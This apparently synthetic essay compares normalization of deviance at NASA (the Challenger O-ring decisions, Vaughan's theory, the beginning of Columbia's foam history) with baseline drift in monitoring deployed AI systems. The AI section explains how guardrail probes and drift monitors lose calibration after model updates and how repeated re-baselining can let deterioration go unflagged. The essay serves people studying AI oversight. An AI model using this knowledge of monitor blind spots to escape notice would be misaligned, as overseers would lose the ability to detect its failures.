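# Normalization of Deviance and Shifting Baselines: How Reference Points Drift, and Whether AI Monitoring Drifts the Same Way

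## Baselines, monitors and what an update does to them

Normalization of deviance and shifting baseline syndrome both describe how a group's idea of what is normal can move a long way through small changes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the name "normalization of deviance" to a process in which a group repeatedly examines a departure (an observation that differs from what the design or the standard led people to expect), accepts it, and from then on treats it as expected. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after earlier flights had returned with damaged O-ring seals. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly coined "shifting baseline syndrome" for each generation's tendency to take the conditions it first knew as the standard and so overlook earlier losses.

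The people in Vaughan's account see the departure and discuss it, while those in Pauly's mostly cannot see it because their own experience does not go back far enough for comparison.

Companies that run AI systems face what looks like a similar situation. They keep replacing the models behind their products, and after each replacement someone has to decide what counts as normal behaviour for the new system. There is little evidence on whether those decisions drift in the way Vaughan or Pauly described. Judging whether they do requires some knowledge of how monitoring works and why its reference points move.

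### What a monitor compares

A monitor tracks some measure of a deployed AI system, such as its error rate, the number of an agent's actions that a filter flags as suspicious, or the distribution of users' inputs. Two flags per thousand runs could be excellent for one product and alarming for another, so the operator needs a baseline, which is the recorded state or value that staff use to judge whether later observations are normal. The operator also sets an alarm limit, which is how far the monitored value may move from the baseline before someone must act.

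Ordinary software monitoring, which tracks things like speed and outages, misses much of what matters in an AI system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a system can stay online and return well-formed answers while their quality or safety declines. The paper reviews 94 academic and industry sources and divides monitoring into six stages: defining the monitor, observing the system, detecting a deviation, notifying someone, analysing the cause and responding. The choice of baseline and limit belongs to the first stage, before any live data arrive. This choice matters because the same measurement can support different conclusions under different baselines. A statistical test can establish that the inputs have changed without showing that the change does any harm, so after an alarm somebody still has to find out what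 happened.

The large cloud companies describe the arrangement similarly. Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring* uses the baseline dataset as a reference point for comparison with more recent data. Amazon Web Services' *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends collecting baseline figures during normal operation, including busy and quiet periods, and then defining how large a deviation is acceptable.

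Drift monitors can use baselines of different ages. Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning service lets users compare current data with either the model's training data or recent data from live use. Recent live data is the default, so an operator can have a moving baseline without having chosen one. According to *Set up Drift Monitors*, a guide from the monitoring software vendor Arize, a moving window of live data suits the detection of sudden drift, and training data suits gradual drift. If a value creeps upward over months, a baseline made of the last few weeks rises with it, and the gap between them stays small. These settings mostly concern the statistics of inputs and predictions, and they are not evidence that any developer has lost track of a safety problem.

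### Why an update forces a choice

Re-baselining means replacing the old baseline with one measured on the current system, usually after an update. It is often the only sensible option, because the old baseline describes a system that no longer exists, and the work may have changed too. It can still sound like changing the standard to suit the results.

Suppose an AI agent used to take ten actions in a typical run, and a new version that can handle longer tasks takes twenty. If the same fraction of actions is flagged, the number of flagged actions per thousand runs doubles, even though the agent is no more careless at any single step. New tools have a similar effect, since an agent that can run code has more ways to trip a filter than one that can only read files. The users may change too. A company that opens its product to security researchers will see more legitimate requests that look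 like attacks.

The monitor itself can also change. Many monitors now use a second AI model to judge the first one's output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists several ways such a judge can shift: its developer updates the underlying model, someone revises the scoring rubric, or staff recalibrate it on new labels from clinicians. A jump in the score after any of these changes may not reflect a change in the monitored system.

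Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, directly measured what happens when a model is updated but its monitor is not. The monitor was a guardrail probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, scores each prompt, and flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold. Shire and Kim set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or the threshold. They tested 16 public model updates in 18 test cases. In the first batch of nine cases, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight. In the second batch, it at least doubled in two and fell to half or less in one. The batches differed in both the kind of update and the input format, so it is unclear why their results differed. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In a service that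 handles a million harmless prompts a day, that would increase false alarms from about 10,000 a day to about 151,000.

The probe could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as before. Its AUROC, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a classifier ranks one above the other, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any case. The false-alarm rate had moved off target because the scores had shifted while the threshold stayed the same. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts scored on the new model, the rate returned to its target in all nine cases of the first batch.

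The justification for re-baselining is very clear here, because the set of prompts already known to be harmless and the 1% target for false alarms both stayed fixed while the threshold moved. In the one case that went the other way, the untouched threshold had made the guardrail more lenient than its operator intended, so keeping an old setting is not automatically the cautious choice. Resetting the threshold restores the false-alarm rate, but measuring how many harmful prompts the probe still catches requires a separate test on prompts known to be harmful.

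False alarms take up staff time and can also cause alert fatigue, in which engineers who see too many pointless alarms stop responding properly to any of them. Fifteen of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed mention alert fatigue or other problems with alert quality and thresholds. An operator who keeps an obsolete baseline out of caution may end up with a monitor that everybody ignores.

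*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organizations recalibrate baselines, detection thresholds and alert triggers at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and again after model updates, changes to safety filters or large shifts in the data. It also recommends logging and validating each of these decisions. This is a real safeguard, since a good log would let an investigator reconstruct the earlier baselines. But under the recalibration guideline, organizations need not keep measuring the new system against the old baseline, so each change can pass validation without anyone checking how much the baseline has shifted in total.

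### One update, in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a company runs an AI agent whose monitor flags 2.0 actions per 1,000 runs. The company uses that rate as the baseline and sets the alarm limit 25% higher, at 2.5. After an update, the rate settles at 2.4, which is below the limit, so no alarm sounds. The company then resets the baseline to 2.4, as the guidance recommends, and the same 25% rule raises the limit to 3.0.

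Nobody has broken or relaxed a rule, but a rate of 2.8 no longer sets off the alarm, as it would have before the update. The limit is now 50% above the original baseline.

The flag rate alone doesn't show whether the company was right to accept 2.4. If the rate came from 10,000 runs, flags rose from 20 to 24, and a count of about 20 varies by four or five through chance alone (assuming that flags occur independently). The agent may be doing longer tasks, or the filter may have become more sensitive. In any of these cases, the new baseline corrects an outdated comparison. But the agent may now more often take the kind of action that the monitor is meant to catch. The company would then have accepted a deterioration as normal, and the paperwork for the update would be the same as in the other cases.

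The question for what follows is when a moved baseline is a correction and when it is an acceptance of something that should have been stopped.

A single step of this kind may be harmless even if it is a mistake. The greater worry is baseline creep, in which successive re-baselinings each look acceptable but keep moving the baseline in the same direction. The usual proposal for detecting it is a fixed anchor, a baseline kept unchanged across updates so that the operator can measure the total movement. In the example, the company could store a large set of old tasks with the original agent's flag rate on them, and run every later version on the same set. If the new agent draws 2.0 flags per 1,000 runs on the old tasks, the extra flags in live use probably come from new work. If it draws 2.4, harder tasks no longer explain the increase well, though a changed filter still could. The company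 could test for that by rerunning the filter on stored transcripts of the old agent.

Anchors have blind spots of their own. On the medical judge, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* makes the point that re-scoring a fixed set of cases labelled by clinicians can reveal a change in how the judge behaves on those cases, but not whether it is reliable on the patients now coming in. The paper's remedy is to add clinician review of fresh cases. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, takes a similar line and recommends testing every update on both a persistent set of requests and a fresh one. It also offers a simple statistic for the change between one version and the next:

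D(t, t+1) = Pr[ g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x) ]

Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for it, such as answering, refusing, escalating to a person or authorizing an action. D is the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request, which the operator estimates on the persistent set. If 30 of 1,000 stored requests get a different outcome, D is 0.03. These changes aren't necessarily failures, since the new outcomes may be better, but somebody should read those 30 requests. D doesn't detect changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. It also covers only one update at a time, so to measure the total change, an operator would have to compare the current version's outcomes with the stored outcomes of the first version.

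### What makes such monitoring hard

All this assumes an operator with a sound baseline, reliable labels and time to investigate. Many operators seem to lack some of these. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, collects the difficulties that practitioners report. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Its list of gaps includes establishing baselines and thresholds. One workshop participant asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and others wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction.

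Another obstacle is missing ground truth, meaning trustworthy labels for what the right output would have been. Such labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. Without them, nobody at the invented company could say, at the time of re-baselining, whether the additional flagged actions had been dangerous. An agent given the same task twice may also do two different things, which makes a small real change harder to separate from noise. A fixed anchor is a form of long-term tracking, so it requires additional logging and longer observation, and someone has to keep the old test set working while the tools around it change.

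Workshop participants said it was difficult to adapt to rapid releases from vendors, and an operator who rents a model from another company may have little say over when the next version arrives. Participants also described a "move fast and break things" attitude, even in fields where errors have grave consequences. Rao and colleagues list balancing competitive pressure and oversight as a separate barrier. They leave open what should trigger a new evaluation and how often evaluations should take place.

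The NIST report is good evidence that people in the field recognize these problems, but weaker evidence of how common they are. It draws on notes of unrecorded discussions and on selected papers, and it does not estimate how many organizations have each problem. Field data on how well monitors perform are also scarce. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate the method or tool in live use.

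Rao and colleagues do not list baseline creep in their tables of gaps, barriers and open questions, and the other review does not include it among its 19 monitoring challenges. It may be rare, but operators could also hardly report it unless they had kept the old baseline for comparison.

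## The case for normalization of deviance: the Challenger O-rings

We can trace how the baseline moved for the space shuttle's booster seals because early records exist. Every shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which then fell into the sea. NASA recovered and reused them, so engineers could take them apart after nearly every flight and inspect the seals. Before each launch, contractors and managers had to certify in writing that the boosters were fit to fly. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reconstructs the seals' history from the first tests to Challenger's last flight. Many writers call this commission the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, William Rogers.

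### The joint and its two seals

Each booster consisted of four steel cases stacked end to end. Where two cases met, a projecting rim on one (the tang) fitted into a slot on the other (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each running around the booster, sealed the gap between the tang and the clevis. Workers packed putty into the space between the cases to shield the rubber from the heat of the burning fuel.

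Morton Thiokol, the contractor that designed and built the boosters, expected the joint to seal itself. At ignition, pressure inside the motor would push the putty toward the primary O-ring, compressing the air trapped between them. The air would then force the ring into the gap and seal it. If the primary ring failed to seal, the pressure would drive the secondary ring into place in the same way. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch either ring, so the original baseline was no contact and no erosion.

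Thiokol had borrowed much of the design from the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever made. The Titan joint had a single O-ring, and its closely fitting insulation kept most of the pressure off the ring. Thiokol added a second ring as a backup. The second ring also allowed a leak check, in which technicians pumped air through a small port into the space between the rings. When NASA chose Thiokol in 1973, mainly on cost, its selection officials specifically praised this feature. But the second ring required a longer tang, which bent more easily under pressure.

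In 1977, Thiokol tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The steel held, but instruments at the leak-check port showed the joint's tang and clevis bending away from each other. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would close together. Arnold Thompson, who supervised structures at Thiokol, later put the opening at up to 0.052 inch. This effect, which engineers called joint rotation, widened the gap in the first fraction of a second after ignition, just when the rings had to fill it. It also meant that the secondary ring might lose contact with the metal.

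Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent to his superiors in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either. In February 1979 Ray also took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. Officials at one of them told him that the gap was larger than any they had seen and suggested a different type of seal. NASA and Thiokol later fitted larger rings and thicker shims (thin metal strips that tighten the joint), but they kept the basic design.

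So the earliest departure came more than three years before the first shuttle flew, and some of the people who saw it objected clearly.

### A backup that existed on paper

In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R. The 1 meant that failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, and the R meant that the part had a backup. In the same entry, NASA's staff wrote that they could not verify the backup once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum expected pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the shuttle program, told the Commission that he would have classified a part with that description as Criticality 1, without the R.

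After the second shuttle flight, STS-2, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring in the right booster to a depth of 0.053 inch. The damage was in a field joint, one of the joints between case segments that crews assembled at the launch site. Nobody raised the erosion at any level of the readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. Thiokol suspected small holes in the putty and began to test different ways of applying it.

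By the summer of 1982, further tests had convinced Marshall's management that Ray had been right about the secondary ring. On December 17, Marshall removed the R from the joint's criticality rating. The revised entry described a leak past the primary ring as a single point of failure that could cause the loss of the mission, vehicle and crew. NASA's written requirements for the shuttle called for such systems to survive at least one failure, and the joint no longer met them. Michael Weeks, an associate administrator at NASA headquarters, signed a waiver on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two NASA managers told investigators that the agency had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

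The reclassification made the official standard stricter, but most of the people who worked under it did not change their minds about the joint. Glynn Lunney, who handled the waiver as program manager, testified that he had assumed there would be two working seals unless the parts fit together unusually badly. Several managers at Marshall held the same view. Some Thiokol and Marshall documents still listed the joint as 1R long after December 1982. Anyone comparing only the formal classifications would conclude that NASA had become more cautious.

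### An accepted depth of erosion

The tenth flight, 41-B, launched in February 1984 and came back with erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint (where the exhaust nozzle meets the motor case). This time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers believed that hot gas was shooting through holes in the putty and striking the ring in a narrow jet, which they calculated could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch cut away still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi). In March, Marshall concluded in its tracking system that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". On March 30 the top-level review approved the next flight, 41-C, while accepting that some erosion might occur.

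These figures left a margin of about 5.5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later told the Commission that the margin had been a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the 0.125 inch missing from a ring that had sealed in a later test with the 0.053 inch eroded on STS-2, the worst field-joint erosion on any flight. Alton Keel, who was questioning him, pointed out that the flight reviews had relied on 0.090 and 0.095 inch. Mulloy's margin was larger because his reference point was the worst damage so far rather than the worst damage that engineers thought possible.

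A few people objected at the time. Keith Coates at Marshall complained in February 1984 that Thiokol had not supplied data to justify its confidence in a damaged ring. George Morefield, chief engineer of another booster contractor, reminded Mulloy that Titan rockets had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure, but judged the shuttle's joint more likely to fail. In April NASA headquarters ordered a formal review of the seals. Thiokol sent a plan in May, but the final response came about 15 months later.

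The 0.090-inch calculation also assumed that the ring had already sealed when the jet struck it. Engineers distinguished this damage from blow-by, in which hot gas flows past a ring that has not yet sealed and erodes it much faster. The calculation put no upper limit on erosion from blow-by.

### The cold flight and the constraint

Shuttle mission 51-C launched on January 24, 1985, with its O-rings at 53°F. It was the coldest launch up to then. Gas had passed the primary ring in two field joints, and a secondary ring showed the effect of heat for the first time in flight. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, recalled that the grease between the rings was "blackened just like coal". He described the start of ignition as a race between the ring sealing and the ring eroding.

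Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that it could happen again on the next flight, but called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to the next level of review. Headquarters received only a single chart, on February 21, and it did not mention temperature. The chart listed the risk as acceptable because of limited exposure and redundancy, even though NASA had declared more than two years earlier that the joint had no reliable backup.

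Thiokol followed up with bench tests of how well the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. These figures were worrying because the joint had well under a second to seal, and Thiokol passed them to Marshall in August.

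Meanwhile, inspectors had taken apart a nozzle joint from 51-B, a flight in April. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inch, almost twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held, but hot gas had eroded it by 0.032 inch. In July, Mulloy and Marshall's problem committee imposed a launch constraint, a formal requirement that a problem be resolved or justified before the next flight. Mulloy then waived it for each of the next six flights and for Challenger's last one. In *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, another chapter of its report, the Commission found that neither the program manager in Houston nor the head of space flight at headquarters knew about the constraint or the six waivers during the readiness review for Challenger's last flight.

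Thiokol blamed the damage on a leak check run at too low a pressure, which had allowed putty to hide a ring that was not sealing, and proposed raising the pressure. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had failed so badly for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint should have become suspect too. Mulloy answered that the field joints were already getting the higher-pressure check.

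By then, some engineers at Thiokol were alarmed. Boisjoly wrote to his vice president on July 31 that if the same thing happened in a field joint, success or failure would be "a jump ball" and failure would mean loss of life. Thiokol set up a task force in August. On October 1 Robert Ebeling, a manager whose staff worked on the seals, began a memorandum with the word "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were obstructing the work. When Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on August 19, they called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but still recommended flying. The Commission judged that the history presented in that briefing was detailed enough to require a correction before another launch.

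In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problems in the tracking system, though Thiokol had no fix. Brian Russell wrote the request and listed 17 reasons for it. When Rogers asked him why he would close an unsolved problem, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, Marshall staff marked the problems closed. Mulloy testified that this was a clerical error and that he had meant to keep reviewing the issue flight by flight. The constraint did not come up in the review for the next launch.

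That launch was Challenger's mission 51-L, the shuttle's 25th flight. On the evening of January 27, with hard frost forecast overnight, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA and recommended against launching below 53°F. Marshall's managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers conferred off the call, then recommended launching. The Commission's table of flights gives the joint temperature the next morning as 31°F, 22 degrees colder than at any previous launch. (Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives 36°F at liftoff, presumably the air temperature.) A joint in the right booster failed, and all seven crew members died.

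Even the engineers who tried to stop the launch based their temperature limit on experience. They chose 53°F because it was the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, even though hot gas had leaked past its primary O-rings.

### What drifted

The deepest erosion on any primary O-ring in a recovered field joint was 0.053 inch, on STS-2, the second flight. A manager who plotted field-joint depth by flight would have seen nothing deeper in the four years before the accident, and so no steady progression toward failure. Erosion in the nozzle joint did get much worse, reaching 0.171 inch on 51-B, but the joint that destroyed Challenger was a field joint.

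The accepted limit moved much more. In the original design, any contact between hot gas and rubber meant the joint had failed to work as intended. By March 1984, 0.090 inch of erosion was officially tolerable. By February 1985, gas blowing past a primary ring was officially tolerable too. From July 1985, NASA kept flying even though a primary ring had failed completely, on the grounds that it had found the cause.

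Damage also became more frequent. NASA had recovered the boosters from eight flights before 41-B, and two of these flights had erosion or heat effects on a field or nozzle O-ring. Of the next 15 flights in the Commission's table, 12 did. The Commission wrote that over half the missions from 41-B onward had erosion or blow-by in the field joints, but a count from its own table gives six of the 15, one of which had only signs of heat. Either figure is well above the single field-joint case in the first nine flights.

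Much of this increase seems to have come from a safety measure. Technicians first tested the seals with air at 50 psi, but at that pressure the putty alone could hold the air in, so a faulty ring might pass. NASA and Thiokol therefore raised the pressure in stages to 200 psi, which was enough to blow through the putty and test the ring itself. The air left holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes gave the hot gas a path to the ring. In the nozzle joint, the share of flights with ring damage rose from 12% at 50 psi to 56% at 100 psi and 88% at 200 psi.

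Russell told the Commission that Thiokol had realized this would happen, and Mulloy agreed that the leak check was one cause of the holes. They accepted more erosion so they could be more confident that each ring could seal. This was reasonable if erosion was harmless and a badly seated ring was the main danger.

Other things changed besides the pressure. Thiokol had started using putty from a different manufacturer in the summer of 1983, shortly before the damage became common, and the flights took place at different temperatures. Flight records alone cannot separate these influences, so the rise in frequency is poor evidence that the joint itself was deteriorating. But the rise did change how people thought about erosion, because damage that turned up on most flights no longer surprised anyone.

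### Vaughan's cycle

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted escalating risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time.'" Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. He said each safe return seemed to show that NASA could lower its standards "a little bit."

Diane Vaughan also found that NASA had accepted more and more risk, but she gave a different account of what people thought they were doing. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) applies her findings to forest firefighting and specifies that normalization happens in official decisions, after the group has considered what it first saw as a sign of danger. A group that never noticed the O-ring erosion, or noticed it and hid it, would not be normalizing it.

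Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015), a new edition of her 1996 book, follows the process through the flights of 1981 to 1985. Each round had five steps: a signal of potential danger, an official act acknowledging it, a review of the evidence, an official act accepting the risk, and a launch. The decisions after 41-B fit this pattern well. The charred rings were the signal, Thiokol's problem report acknowledged it, and the review produced the comparison of 0.090 with 0.095 inch. NASA accepted the risk on March 30, 1984, and launched 41-C a week later.

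Each review in the cycle took the result of the last one as its standard. When the damage from 51-C reached headquarters in February 1985, for example, the one-page chart justified accepting it partly by citing the readiness review for 41-C. But that earlier review had concerned jets of gas striking rings that had already sealed, while 51-C had blow-by, a different and more dangerous kind of damage.

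Marshall's 1980 written definition kept a launch constraint in force until someone had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy told the Commission that he asked whether the latest observation was "within our experience base" and whether earlier analysis still held. Under this test, every flight that returned safely with damage enlarged the range of damage considered acceptable on the next. The Commission criticized the same flaw in the tracking system, which followed up only anomalies outside the data from earlier flights.

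In Vaughan's view, the most important decision was the first one, when the group expected no damage, found some, and judged it acceptable. Every later decision had a precedent and looked correct, even unremarkable, and the participants did not notice that the decisions all went in the same direction. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* quotes her as saying they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk."

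The record suggests, however, that the first in-flight departure, the erosion on STS-2, did not go through the full cycle, because NASA's reviewers never formally examined it before the next flight. Later reviews instead cited the 1984 acceptance of 41-B's damage as precedent.

Vaughan also explains why experienced engineers missed a pattern that looks obvious in hindsight. Some of the signals were mixed, because a damaged flight was often followed by clean ones, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Others were weak, because the conditions seemed unlikely to recur. Before 51-C, for example, there were three nights at around 20°F, which was so unusual for Florida that the engineers did not expect it to happen again. By 1985 erosion had become routine, appearing on almost every flight. The engineers had predicted this, so they took it as confirming that they understood the joint.

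This explanation works best for the ordinary erosion of 1984 and 1985, and less well for 51-B, where the damage was almost twice the model's limit and Mulloy himself called the erosion of a secondary ring "new and significant". Boisjoly did not regard it as routine either. Although Vaughan quotes him as saying that there was "no scramble to get temperature data" after 51-C, Thiokol had alarming results from its cold-rubber tests by June. Vaughan replies that even the worried engineers, including those who later opposed the Challenger launch, kept signing formal recommendations that the boosters were an acceptable risk. The record supports her here, and this is probably the strongest evidence for her theory, since there would be little need for the idea of normalization if managers had simply overruled the engineers every time.

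### The three causes

The cycle describes how the limit moved. Vaughan gives three causes that together explain why nobody stopped it: the production of culture within the work group, the culture of production around it, and structural secrecy.

The production of culture refers to the shared belief that the joint was safe, which the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters built up through their own decisions. They worked on an experimental vehicle that came back from every mission with something wrong, so problems were normal. NASA had a written procedure, "The Acceptable Risk Process", for judging the risks that remained after engineers had done what they could, and phrases such as "acceptable erosion" were everyday language. Each analysis that found the joint safe strengthened the shared belief, and so did each successful landing.

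Vaughan uses "culture of production" to mean the pressures that NASA as a whole had absorbed from outside. Congress had funded the Apollo moon program generously, but NASA won support for the shuttle by promising that it would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites, which required frequent launches. After the fourth flight NASA declared the shuttle "operational", which implied that testing was over. Engineers understood that the schedule mattered without being told. NASA did stop flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But *System Effects*, Vaughan's chapter on both shuttle accidents, explains that NASA could not delay flights to fully study an ambiguous problem that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. In the ASA Culture Section's interview *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018), she said that the belief in acceptable risk arose in the work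 group and that the culture of production pushed it forward.

Vaughan's "culture of production" includes two standards that sound sensible. NASA's engineering tradition required rigorous, quantitative arguments, and its bureaucracy required people to follow procedures. As long as the group had numbers to show that the boosters were safe to fly, an engineer with only a bad feeling about the joint could not interrupt the schedule to run tests. People who had completed every required step felt that they had done everything possible for safety.

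Structural secrecy is the way an organization's structure keeps the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee it, even if nobody is hiding anything. NASA's readiness reviews began with the contractor's certification and moved up through Marshall and Houston to headquarters. Officials at each level depended on the analysis of the people below them. Once the work group had judged the erosion acceptable, everyone above it started from that conclusion. Much could get lost on the way, as when the 18-page analysis of 51-C was cut to one chart. NASA's internal safety office also depended on the agency for its money and authority, and it could not run independent tests. An outside panel was more independent but visited only occasionally.

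Vaughan overstates when she writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem and its history. John Young, the chief astronaut, wrote after the accident of "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told investigators that he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no backup. But her argument requires only that those who did hear about the erosion heard it described as solved or tolerable, and the surviving review documents mostly present it that way.

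The Commission described many of the same events as failures of communication by particular managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, that interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. If managers withheld information, NASA could respond by replacing them and tightening the reporting rules. But if the structure itself turned a worrying finding into a reassuring one, new managers in the same positions would probably receive the same reassuring charts.

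### Why Vaughan says that people followed the rules

Vaughan developed this theory after first approaching Challenger as a case of organizational misconduct. She was looking for one to add to a book on the subject, and the Commission's report seemed to supply it, with production pressure, broken rules and a cover-up. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she tried to establish misconduct by checking the three most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's own procedural documents. In the 13th month of her research, she concluded that all three actions complied fully with the rules. She rejected her hypothesis and started to reconstruct every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985.

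Vaughan's sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents in the National Archives, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews. Nearly 60% of the people in those transcripts had never testified before the Commission. Vaughan found that some engineers had favoured launching Challenger, but that only those who had opposed it were called as witnesses.

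Inside NASA, a waiver was a formal procedure, with its own paperwork and signatures, for flying with a risk that someone had analysed, although to an outsider it looks like permission to ignore a safety rule. Vaughan concluded in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that NASA's people were conforming to what their workplace demanded. She called the disaster a mistake rather than misconduct, and one that could happen in any organization. In her phrase "normalization of deviance", "deviance" describes how the conduct looked from outside.

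She reads the teleconference before the launch in the same way. Thiokol's engineers prepared their charts in a hurry, because they had set themselves a deadline: at 12:30 a.m. crews would begin to fuel the shuttle, and draining it again was expensive. The charts were inconsistent. They proposed a limit of 53°F but included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F and data showing trouble at 75°F. Some came from earlier presentations in which Thiokol had used the same figures to recommend launching. By the usual standard, which required quantitative proof, the argument was weak, and according to Vaughan all but two of the engineers agreed that it was unlikely to persuade the managers. (A comparison of all flights would have made the case for a link with temperature much stronger, but nobody had done one.)

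Marshall's managers attacked the analysis, as reviewers at NASA usually did. This time they were in effect demanding proof that the launch was unsafe. When Thiokol's managers came back from a break with the opposite recommendation, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone had anything to add. The engineers in Utah, whose managers had just overruled them, said nothing. They did not know that during the break people at the other two sites had expected a cancellation, or that Marshall's top decision maker was already listing the people he would have to call to stop the launch.

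Vaughan also argues against the idea that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives. Every launch day had a morning and an afternoon window, and the forecast for the afternoon of January 28 was between 40 and 50°F. Managers who believed that the cold was dangerous could have waited a few hours with little loss to the schedule. Their decision not to wait is fairly good evidence that they did not think they were taking a grave risk, though it does not show that they had good reason for their confidence. Even an afternoon launch would have been below the engineers' limit of 53°F.

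Her claim that NASA's managers "abided by every NASA launch decision rule" is harder to accept fully. The Commission found that Marshall was required by NASA's own problem-reporting rules to tell the program manager in Houston about the July 1985 launch constraint, and didn't. Mulloy's test for waiving the constraint was also looser than Marshall's written definition, although Russell thought the new leak check counted as a corrective action. Other writers dispute her reading on broader grounds.

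A few broken rules do not refute the theory, because the main approvals behind the drift went through official channels. People with the authority to do so signed off on Thiokol's calculation of 0.090 inch, the March 1983 waiver and the acceptance of erosion for 41-C. An auditor who checked only whether each flight had the required approvals would have found most of them in order. The auditor would have had to compare the latest approval with the original design to see how far the limit had moved, and none of the readiness reviews that the Commission described made that comparison.

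## Columbia, and rival explanations of both accidents

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, while returning from a 16-day flight, and all seven crew members died. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing, which let hot gas enter the wing during reentry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the foam problem back to the first shuttle flight and compares NASA's later decisions with the original design rules. In its readiness reviews before the Challenger accident, NASA had not compared its decisions about the O-rings with the original design rules.

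### A rule against debris

The tank held liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen at hundreds of degrees below zero. Workers covered it with foam to keep ice from forming, because falling ice could damage the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. But the foam itself could break off. Fragile heat-resistant tiles covered the orbiter's underside, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) protected the front edges of its wings.

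NASA's design requirements therefore allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from normal wear from the heat of ascent. The tiles and panels had to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-ounce weight dropped one inch. The original baseline was that nothing of any size would hit the orbiter.

Columbia's first flight, in April 1981, was already a large departure. Technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have struggled to clear the vehicle for launch if they had known how much debris to expect. Debris damaged the orbiter on every later flight. NASA had pictures from 79 of the 113 missions, and they show foam coming off on 65. On average, an orbiter landed with 143 pits in its tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

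Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramps, two wedges of foam shaped by hand near the struts that joined the tank to the front of the orbiter. The left ramp lost foam on at least seven flights, including Columbia's last. Only 72 flights had pictures good enough to tell, so the rate was about one in ten. NASA found two of the seven losses only after the Board told it to review the old film.

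### How foam became a maintenance problem

NASA normally recorded a serious foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly. Its rules then required it to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that the problem did not threaten the vehicle or crew. Over the years, reviewers required less and less before they considered a problem resolved.

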